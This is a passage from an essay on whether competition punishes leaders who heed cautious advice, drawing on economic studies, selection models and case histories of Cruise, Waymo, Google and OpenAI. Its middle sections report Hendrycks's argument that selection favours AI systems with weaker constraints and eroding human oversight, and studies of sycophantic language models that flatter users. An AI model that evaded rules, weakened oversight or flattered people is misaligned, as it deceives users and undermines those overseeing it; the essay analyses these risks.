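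### How wrong people are about their rivals

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that structural biologists greatly overestimated the danger of a rival publishing first. They compared survey answers from 822 biologists with 1,611 races in the archive.

| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after a team submits its paper | 27% | 3% |
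| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of losing a race by the resulting loss in citations gives a rough measure of the threat. By this measure, scientists expected to lose about 16% of their citations on average, while data from the archive suggest a loss of 0.6%, so they overestimated the threat by a factor of about 25. The measure leaves out some longer-term harm, since scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work and were slightly more likely to leave the field.

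The races were also far from winner-take-all, since the losing paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, the famous laboratory's paper still received 54%. A leader in a similar position would lose little by taking time over a decision, but might rush for fear of losing much more.

Companies can make the opposite mistake. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment within the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms. About 3,000 firms estimated what share of companies of roughly the same size in their sector were using AI or robots. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms a figure from the previous year's survey. All the firms then said what they expected their competitors to be using by 2027 and what they planned to use themselves.

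Among the half of firms that received no figure, 93% guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the researchers' figure. Part of this gap may be because the researchers' figure included firms that had only planned to adopt the technology by the end of 2024, while the question asked about current use. The researchers relied on the firms that received no figure to measure the error because many of the others could go back and change their first guess after seeing it.

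The correction raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. It had no significant effect on plans to use AI, though Cullen and colleagues could not rule out a modest one. Firms may have been less eager to copy competitors that were mostly still experimenting with AI.

A later experiment did find an effect on planned AI investment. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested similar information on a sample of 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. On average, the firms had underestimated the share of competitors investing in AI by 14 percentage points for domestic competitors and by 7 for those in Germany, France and Italy. Firms that received the correct figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% for the others.

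Firms responded almost entirely to their beliefs about domestic competitors. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors a firm expected to invest in AI, the AI share of its own planned investment rose by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. States might react differently because their main rivals are foreign, as with the United States and China.

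Firms may follow competitors because they fear falling behind, or because they take a competitor's investment as a sign that the technology works. Both motives probably matter. The Italian firms responded even in markets with few strong competitors, where fear should matter less. In the European experiment, firms responded more strongly where domestic competition was greater, which fits the fear of falling behind. Both studies measured plans, which firms may not carry out. Neither measured caution, and a firm that plans to buy more robots may still install them carefully.

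Together with the evidence from biology, these results mean that accurate information about rivals can make a leader more or less inclined to hurry. Scientists who learned the true odds of losing a race would have less reason to hurry, but Italian manufacturers who learned how many competitors used robots became more likely to want robots themselves.

### How a false belief can defeat a good warning

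None of these studies involved advice about a decision, such as an adviser objecting to a plan, so they cannot show directly whether rivalry makes leaders ignore objections. The closest thing to advice was the figure that researchers gave to firms. The Italian firms moved their estimates about a quarter of the way towards it, and the firms in the twelve-country study about a third.

The studies do suggest how a deliberation penalty could affect a leader who has no close rival. Suppose the AI adviser has objected to Arden's payroll agent, so that releasing it now would cost Arden $31 million on average. Arden's only alternative is to delay, which costs $20 million if Brook is far from releasing its own agent and $40 million if Brook is about to. Arden does better by waiting if the chance that Brook is about to release is below 55%.

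If Arden's chief executive puts that chance at 80%, she expects the delay to cost $36 million, so she overrides the objection. If the true chance is only 10%, the delay would have cost $22 million on average, and her decision makes Arden about $9 million worse off. Her misjudgment of Brook causes this loss even if she fully accepted what the adviser told her about the product.

The adviser could also challenge her belief about Brook, much as Forethought's ideal adviser questioned the rumour about competitors. But if she moved only a quarter of the way towards the true figure, as the Italian firms did, she would still put the chance at about 63%. She would then expect the delay to cost $32.5 million and would release the product anyway.

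## Whether competition removes those who listen or those who do not

Arden's chief executive could go on overestimating the threat from Brook for years. Competition might end this, because a company that keeps making $9 million mistakes should fall behind one that doesn't. But if careful companies lose more by waiting than hasty ones lose by failing, competition will remove the careful companies instead.

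### What selection needs

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Alchian argued that an economy can select successful actions even if nobody foresees which they will be. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road had them could predict where the remaining travellers would be. Alchian also warned that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people rather than careful ones who gather facts.

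Selection can change how companies treat AI advice only if companies differ in how they decide and those differences last. The differences must also affect growth or survival over enough rounds of competition to outweigh luck, and later companies must inherit or copy the habits of successful ones.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that the lasting differences between companies lie in their routines, the settled ways they set prices, hire people or test products. In their theory, routines play the role of genes in biology, and companies mostly look for new ones when profits fall too low. A rule that Arden never releases a product until someone has answered the adviser's objections is a routine. If one chief executive heeds objections and her successor ignores them, selection has no lasting habit to act on.

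Companies can also change a release policy quickly and buy the same adviser as their rivals, so the differences between them may disappear before any of them fails. They can copy a rival's willingness to listen to advice as well as its haste, just as other armies copied Prussia's general staff of planners and advisers.

### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

An adviser helps Arden mainly by making its beliefs more accurate. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that, all else equal, people with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible outcome.

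Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and bet against each other on whether each new AI product is faulty. Three in ten are faulty. One investor knows this, while the other thinks it is one in ten. If both divide their stakes in proportion to the probabilities they believe, each faulty product triples the ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to her rival's (0.3 ÷ 0.1), and each sound product reduces that ratio to 78% of its previous value (0.7 ÷ 0.9). After ten products, three of them faulty, she is 4.6 times as rich as her rival. After twenty, six of them faulty, she is 22 times as rich.

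The condition "all else equal" matters because Blume and Easley found that survival also depends on how much people value future wealth over present spending. In the example, if the accurate investor spent 15% of her wealth on research before each bet and her rival spent nothing, she would be slightly poorer than him after ten products. A deliberation penalty works the same way, so better beliefs help Arden outlast Brook only if Arden does not give up too much growth to get them.

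Blume and Easley's result can fail when markets are incomplete, and markets in AI risk are very incomplete. An investor who thinks a laboratory's new model could cause a catastrophe has almost no way to win money from those who think it is safe.

Milton Friedman argued that natural selection favours firms that maximise profit. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley confirmed this for firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, but found that it may not hold when firms grow by attracting investors. Leading AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors, so a hasty laboratory can keep growing as long as investors believe in it.

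Maximising profit can even prevent a firm from surviving. Dutta and Radner showed in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) that an entrepreneur who maximises the expected value of a firm's dividends is certain to fail eventually. Such a firm pays out earnings that a more cautious one would keep in reserve, and a long enough run of losses then bankrupts it. Blume and Easley recount the economist Tjalling Koopmans's objection that anyone who defends an assumption by pointing to who survives should start from survival itself.

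### Fast growth and the risk of ruin

In an invented industry, 100 hasty companies and 100 careful ones start at the same size. In each round, a hasty company grows by 20% but has a 5% risk of ruin. A careful company grows by 15% and has a 1% risk. Average growth per round is

(1 − risk of ruin) × growth of a company that survives,

which is 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.140 for the hasty companies and 0.99 × 1.15 = 1.139 for the careful ones. The table shows what happens on average.

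| | Hasty | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Companies left after 10 rounds | 60 | 90 |
| Size of each survivor (1 at the start) | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Combined size of the survivors | 371 | 366 |
| Companies left after 50 rounds | 8 | 61 |

After 50 rounds, the careful companies outnumber the hasty ones by almost eight to one. But each hasty survivor is more than eight times as large as a careful one, so the two groups still have roughly equal market shares. Competition has removed most of the hasty companies without making the industry as a whole much more careful.

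A small change in the risk of ruin can change which companies gain market share and how quickly. Hasty companies grow faster on average only if their risk of ruin is below about 5.1%. At 5%, they would need about 300 rounds to raise their market share from 50% to 60%. At 10%, the careful companies would reach 60% in about eight rounds. If there are only a handful of AI companies and few rounds, as MacAskill and Davidson expect, selection will correct large mistakes about risk much more reliably than small ones.

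Someone who looks only at the survivors will overrate haste. After ten rounds, every hasty survivor is 53% larger than every careful one, so a list of the 50 largest companies contains only hasty ones. If the risk of ruin were 10%, only 35 hasty companies would be left, but each would still have grown by 20% a round and would still be larger than any careful company.

Imitation can therefore spread haste even when it brings no advantage. A new company that copies one of the largest survivors will choose haste, whereas one that copies a survivor at random has a 60% chance of choosing caution.

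Counting the failures would correct the mistake, but estimating a 5% risk to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 observations, each of one company in one round. Five companies that each release two major models a year would take 180 years to provide that many.

### When one failure ruins everyone

So far, each company's failure has ruined only that company. Now suppose there are five hasty companies and five careful ones, and any failure destroys all ten. With the original risks, the chance that all ten survive ten rounds is about 5%, compared with 37% if all ten are careful. Whenever they survive, the hasty companies have outgrown the careful ones.

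When one company's ruin also ruins all the others, making haste more dangerous no longer helps the careful companies. If a hasty company's risk of ruin is 10%, the chance that anyone is left after ten rounds falls to 0.3%, but when companies do survive, the hasty ones still have 60% of the market. Competition selects by removing some companies and leaving others, so it cannot correct a mistake that removes them all. Until such a mistake happens, the hasty companies gain market share because they grow faster. As in the race models, the assumption of shared ruin fits a loss of control over advanced AI much better than it fits a faulty payroll agent.

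### The argument that competition favours weaker constraints

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems and the organisations that use them. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works best. They also go through generations much faster than living things, so selection can act more often.

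Hendrycks then argues that systems with weaker constraints will tend to win. An AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", and will do better whenever it can gain from a crime without being caught. Organisations face similar pressure. At first people check an AI system's work carefully, but after months without an error they stop to save time, and companies that keep checking fall behind. Eventually, AI systems make important decisions with very little oversight.

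Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which systems learn for themselves, because these systems performed better, although they are much harder to understand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the point to AI systems that help people build more capable but less understandable successors. It calls this behaviour selfish because it reduces human control, whether or not the system intends it.

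Having more options may not make a competitor more successful. Breaking the law helps a competitor only if the gains exceed the penalties, which courts, customers and regulators can raise. Constraints can also be an advantage. For example, a bank may refuse to give an AI agent access to its accounts unless it trusts the agent to obey the rules.

Hendrycks's own example of web browsers, which he describes as an evolving population in which Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, fits this objection. Internet Explorer lost users partly because of its reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack, so safety probably helped the winner. But users could see their browser crash and read about its security holes. MacAskill and Davidson noted that markets put little pressure on how an AI system behaves in a rare emergency.

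Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might favour cooperation, as it sometimes does in nature. He argues that the mechanisms behind it are unlikely to protect people from AI and may backfire. For example, animals that help their relatives can spread the genes they share, but an AI system has more in common with other AI systems than with people. He accepts, however, that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

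### Competition as a check on bad reasoning

Hendrycks treats competition mainly as a danger, but it can also take influence away from people who reason poorly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, discussed this in 2021. Christiano wanted people to be able to deliberate without losing influence to those who don't, but he found the idea of removing competition "scary". A person might never think seriously about how to use his resources, or a community might reason so badly that it keeps getting the facts wrong. Both would normally lose out to people with more sense, but without competition they could keep their resources forever.

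Dai suspected that people might have learned to reason as well as they do only because of competition. He thought today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. Without such pressure, he thought, standards might drift as fashions do, because people hold some beliefs partly to impress others or show loyalty.

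Christiano saw little evidence that societies slide back permanently. Dai agreed that direct evidence was hard to find but thought that public debate was already getting much worse. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. He thought competition might halve the loss from those mistakes, saving about 5% of the future's value.

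These figures are guesses, but the growth-and-ruin example helps show which mistakes competition can correct. It can correct a mistake only if whoever makes it suffers the consequences while there are still rounds left. A company that misjudges its payment agent finds out within weeks. If a whole society misjudges the danger of losing control of AI, there may be no later round in which a wiser society can replace it.

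### How users' preferences shape the adviser

Competition also affects which AI advisers leaders can get, because companies keep and copy the versions that users come back to. Hendrycks warned that this could favour systems that only seem useful, including ones that tell people what they want to hear.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests date from March to August 2025, so they do not cover the newest models.

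The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat the person's actions as justified, and half to one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version felt 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

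This comparison probably overstates the demand for flattery, because the alternative was an AI that condemned the user. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version, since people often took neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with an agreeable AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without saying which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. These people mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

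Agreeable AI kept its appeal over a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants with an agreeable AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than participants with a neutral or challenging one did. They also felt increasingly understood and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found a limit to this preference. Participants made choices about matters such as savings, taxes and sharing money, and some used a chatbot given extra instructions to make them feel confident in their first inclination. They rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made people 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again, so the quality of the model mattered more to them than flattery.

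All 54 other models the researchers tested also leaned towards the user's inclination, but this tendency did not clearly increase after 2024. The ordinary chatbot flattered people but made their choices less extreme and improved their accuracy on questions with a right answer. Users seem to want some agreement, especially about personal troubles, but less than a company could supply.

Even moderate flattery could be expensive for a leader. Suppose the company that makes Arden's adviser softens it so that it objects to half as many flawed products and half as many sound ones. For the payroll agent and similar products, where a delay costs $20 million, the advice would then save Arden $1.4 million per product instead of $2.8 million. But each objection would still have a 31% chance of being correct, so the adviser would seem as reliable as before. The chief executive would also hear "go ahead"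 87% of the time instead of 74%.

The difference would appear in the products the adviser approved, of which 6.9% would be flawed instead of 2.7%. Arden would need to release about 400 products approved by each version of the adviser to have a good chance of detecting this. It would probably have decided which version it preferred long before then.

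## Companies that rushed and companies that waited

In the invented industry of hasty and careful companies, five points of extra growth per round offset the hasty companies' failures and kept them level with the careful ones. Business researchers have long asked how much real companies gain by moving early. For years, business schools and consultants confidently answered that the first company into a market could lock in its customers and leave everyone else to catch up.

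### Whether being first pays

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) and described three sources of advantage. A pioneer may gain a technological lead through experience or by winning a patent race. It may take something scarce, such as a good site or a raw material, before its rivals can. Its customers may also find it costly to switch, which is how Brook kept the firms that had signed up for its payment agent.

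Lieberman and Montgomery also found serious problems with the evidence for first-mover advantage, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts. Researchers had often measured market share instead of profit, and many of the "pioneers" they studied had entered the market after the real pioneer failed.

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis tried to identify the real pioneers. Earlier researchers had mostly asked surviving companies when they entered their markets, and 52% of businesses in the most widely used database called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead read hundreds of articles and books, many written when each market was new. Writers in the 1960s, for example, described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of franchising and the most successful restaurant chain, though a modern reader would guess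 McDonald's.

The table gives results for 36 kinds of product, from chewing gum to personal computers. A pioneer is the first company to sell the product, and an early leader is the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. A brand failed if it stopped selling the product.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
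| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%, so leaving out the failures almost doubles the apparent reward for being first. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis think these early leaders did well because they recognised an opportunity and committed large resources to it.

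The table makes waiting look better than it was, because it counts companies as early leaders only after they had beaten their rivals, and it leaves out late entrants that failed. A fairer test would compare pioneers with all later entrants. If 11 companies entered each market with equal chances, the pioneer would end up leading 9% of the time, so the actual 11% would mean that being first made almost no difference. But about 30 companies made copying machines when Xerox entered in 1959. With that many entrants, an equal chance would be about 3%, and 11% would be a large advantage.

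The delays are also much longer than Arden's. A company that enters five years late can watch a whole market develop, while one that waits six weeks learns mainly from its own tests. Golder and Tellis did not measure profit either, and a pioneer that earned monopoly profits for a few years before leaving the market may have done well.

Later studies of profit were less favorable to pioneers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that, on average across industries, being first reduced long-run profits. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed 66 published tests in 1997, 54 of which supported a first-mover advantage. Tests based on market share were much more likely to show one, and when they excluded these and avoided some other questionable methods, they found no advantage. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman himself now thinks that first movers do badly on balance.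 He adds that being first is better in some circumstances and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

One of those circumstances is a slow-moving market. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers do best when neither the market nor the technology changes quickly. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks, for example, lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. AI has changed much faster than mobile networks did, which suggests that a lead based on a better model will not last long.

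A lead could last longer if a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that even fast followers struggle to displace popular social networks and gaming platforms. But *First In, First Out* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004), a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, found that pioneers generally survived for less time when this effect was strong, except with more radical products. A pioneer has to guess what customers will want from a new kind of platform and may find it hard to change course if the guess is wrong, so the second or third company to arrive can still win a very large market.

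Lieberman thinks giant companies should usually follow quickly once someone else has paid to create the market, while a small startup has little choice but to be first in a market or a niche. If Arden is large and Brook is small, a six-week delay may therefore hurt Arden less than it would hurt Brook.

### Whether careful deciders are slow

All of this concerns when companies enter a market, but a company can consult widely and still enter early. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines how eight microcomputer companies made important decisions in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing rapidly. Eisenhardt and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team and reconstructed one or two decisions per company, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. Four companies took six weeks to four months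 to decide, and the other four took six to 18 months.

The fast companies used more information than the slow ones. Their executives tracked orders, cash, stock and rivals' moves every day or week, so they knew their company's position when a decision came up. One of the slow companies spent about six months forecasting technical trends. The fast teams usually compared three or four options at once, which showed them the weaknesses of each and gave them alternatives if their first choice failed. When one company's preferred partner left the negotiations, its president quickly made a deal with another. The slow teams considered only two options, and three of the four did not look at the second until the first had failed.

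Each fast company also had an experienced counsellor, usually an older executive the chief executive could discuss anything with. One new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant who had run two companies. Three of the slow companies had no counsellor, and the fourth relied on two executives in their early thirties. Eisenhardt thinks counsellors speed up decisions partly because they give leaders the confidence to act.

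Leaders who skipped consultation did not necessarily save time. At one slow company, the chief executive worked alone on a new product for most of a year, and his whole team opposed it when he presented it. With a deadline approaching, he chose a different product without asking anyone. In the fast companies, everyone had a say, and if they could not agree, the chief executive decided, often with the executive most affected. The companies that waited for full agreement sometimes got it only after the main opponents resigned.

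The fast companies also tended to do better. Two of them were growing strongly and sold shares to the public, while one slow company went bankrupt and another lost 30% of its sales. Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous, and there were exceptions. One of the fast companies lost almost 13 times its revenue in 1984, and one of the slow ones recovered after it hired a new chief executive. With only eight companies, it is hard to tell whether slow decisions caused poor results or executives at struggling companies argued more.

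A larger study, Baum and Wally's *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003), also linked quick decisions to success. It used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster strategic decisions predicted higher growth and profit later on. Those years included the dotcom boom, when investors may have rewarded speed more than usual. The few other studies conflict, and Shepherd (2020) considers it an open question whether speed helps or harms the quality of decisions.

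Studies of decision speed cannot show whether listening to objections puts a company at a disadvantage, because a company that hears an objection on Monday and changes its plan on Tuesday counts as fast. Yang, Christensen and their colleagues come closer to measuring care. They surveyed 262 chief executives who had graduated from Harvard Business School, some of whom followed formal, deliberate processes while others relied heavily on instinct. Companies with more structured processes were larger and added employees faster. Larger companies can also afford more process, so the structure may partly result from their success.

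Leaders may have a reason to hurry even if careful decisions are no worse. In research described by Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, stock analysts preferred new chief executives to be cautious at troubled companies, but to act as soon as possible at healthy companies that had promoted them from within. Pausing to take advice at a successful company may therefore lower its share price before it loses any customers to rivals.

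### Trials with founders and business owners

Trials avoid the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning companies to different ways of making decisions. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four such trials, covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders attended the same number of classes and learned the same business tools, such as customer interviews and surveys. Half of them also learned to set out a theory of why their idea should succeed, derive predictions from it and test them, as scientists do.

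A London entrepreneur who sold consumer electronics theorized that customers knew little about technology and wanted a problem solved, so he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

The training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their idea. Overall, 34% of firms did so, which implies roughly 39% of trained founders and 29% of the others. Trained founders also gave up about 2.7 weeks sooner. They were more likely to change their product or target customers once, and less likely to keep changing them. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the method taught founders to doubt their ideas and demand stronger evidence before committing.

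The trained founders nevertheless earned about €7,000 more revenue on average, even counting those who quit. That is a large difference when the average for all firms was under €16,000. But a few companies earned far more than the rest, up to €1.5 million, which makes the average unreliable. The estimate was positive in all four trials but statistically clear in only one. Most of the combined gain came from London, where the programme also admitted established small firms.

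These results count against the idea that doubt is a luxury. But they do not measure how long deliberation takes, because both groups spent the same hours in class. Most of the founders were also at an early stage, with no rival about to take their market. A company in a close race would benefit from dropping a bad idea 2.7 weeks sooner, but it could fall behind if it spent a month testing a good one.

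AI advice has had less consistent effects. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, an AI adviser harmed struggling businesses and may have helped successful ones. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that four in five of the owners had never used generative AI before. One of the stronger owners, who ran a car wash, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café started renting out gaming accessories. The struggling owners cut prices, which reduced their margins without attracting enough new business.

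Acting on bad suggestions hurt the weaker owners, so an adviser that objected more might have helped them. The researchers' proposals include human support for important decisions and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. They did not test whether owners would heed such warnings.

Newer trials have not yet measured the effect on companies. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in summer entrepreneurship programmes to practise with simulated AI colleagues who challenged them. These students wrote better business plans than students with ordinary AI tools. In *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera (2026) registered a trial that will show small firms how they compare with others in their industry, partly to correct overconfidence. It will measure sales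 and profits, but the final survey is not due until 2027. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson (2026) registered another trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala.

### Cruise and Waymo

Two companies, Cruise and Waymo, ran large driverless taxi services in San Francisco in 2023. General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cruise was the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, in June 2022, but Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Either could therefore count as the pioneer, depending on how one defines the market.

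In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that their driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, but neither company held back in response. Cruise was also expanding quickly into other cities, including Houston and Dallas.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. Cruise's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injuring her.

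The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and played a video of the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive the officials, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision.

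California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

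Waymo kept growing. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion and said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It reported that in 127 million driverless miles its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

The record only partly supports the idea that Cruise failed because it rushed and Waymo succeeded because it listened. Cruise could have told regulators about the dragging in one sentence, without delaying anything. Its silence shows how hiding bad news can hurt a company, not what a company gives up by heeding a warning before a launch. Waymo has also rejected objections. In late 2025 its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the school district asked it to suspend service while children were getting on and off. Waymo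 declined, though it recalled its software to fix the fault.

Funding explains much of the difference between Cruise and Waymo. General Motors, Cruise's parent, said that a robotaxi business would take too much time and capital in an increasingly competitive market. Alphabet, which had enormous advertising profits, had supported Waymo for 11 years before the Phoenix service opened to everyone. An equally patient parent company might have kept Cruise going after the crash.

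Luck mattered too, since the hit-and-run driver could have thrown the pedestrian in front of a Waymo car. When the crash happened, each company had driven only several million miles without a human driver. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so neither company had driven enough to show how often its cars would cause the rarest and worst accidents. Waymo's software might have handled the same collision better in 2023, but its later safety record cannot prove that.

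Comparing one famous failure with one famous success also leaves out companies that might change the lesson. In March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives to warn that its test cars were having too many accidents. Five days later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber gave up the unit in 2020. Uber comes closer than Cruise to being a company that ignored a good adviser. Argo AI had no comparable scandal, but it closed in October 2022 because its owners, Ford and Volkswagen, no longer wanted to pay for it.

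### Google and OpenAI

Google had the technology for a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. Two of Meena's researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it. Google's executives refused, partly because they thought it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

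OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said that the board had learned of the release from Twitter, so the company's leaders had not consulted the directors who oversaw them. Within two months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that people trusted Google's answers, so errors could damage its reputation more than a startup's.

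Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bard opened to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT. A year later, Google had to stop its Gemini models from generating pictures of people after they produced historically absurd ones. Some of the harm Google suffered from its delay therefore came from the way it tried to catch up.

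The most lasting harm to Google from waiting was probably that people got into the habit of using ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Google had also lost Shazeer and De Freitas, and in 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought them back.

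But Google's search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, although many people had predicted that its search business would collapse. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google lost the leading position in chatbots because of its delay, but it was still able to compete, and by late 2026 it again had some of the strongest models available to the public.

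Safety advice explains only part of Google's caution. A chatbot that answers questions directly could also reduce clicks on search ads, so Google had less to gain from releasing one than OpenAI did. Its executives might have waited even if every researcher had called Meena safe. OpenAI was sometimes careful too, and spent months testing GPT-4 while ChatGPT was becoming popular.

Google could withstand the delay because it had huge profits, its own AI chips and products with billions of users. In Lieberman's terms, it was a giant that could follow. A startup that held back a working chatbot for almost three years would probably have run out of money or lost its staff to someone who would release one. Google itself lost two employees this way.

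OpenAI was also lucky. It expected little from ChatGPT, which it presented as a research preview, and the model behind it was only modestly better than ones developers could already use. Meta had released a language model two weeks earlier without the same success. It withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because the model made up plausible nonsense.

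One way to reduce hindsight bias is to start with the companies that had a capable chatbot, or something close to it, in late 2022 and sort them by what they had done before anyone knew the result. Google and Anthropic had held theirs back. Anthropic had a working version of Claude that summer but did not release it until March 2023. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had released theirs. Four years later, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the leaders. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, and Character.AI's founders were back at Google. Five companies are far too few to show that waiting helps, and the list omits any that failed too early to be remembered. It does show that companies could give up the first few months of a very important market and still be near the front four years later, if they had the money to keep going.

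## Speed and counsel in rivalry between states

Google survived its late start in chatbots because OpenAI could take its users but not attack it. A government that falls behind has more to fear, since a rival might use its lead to dictate terms or win a war. A state in a military race should therefore have the strongest case of any competitor for ignoring a cautious adviser.

### The military case for speed

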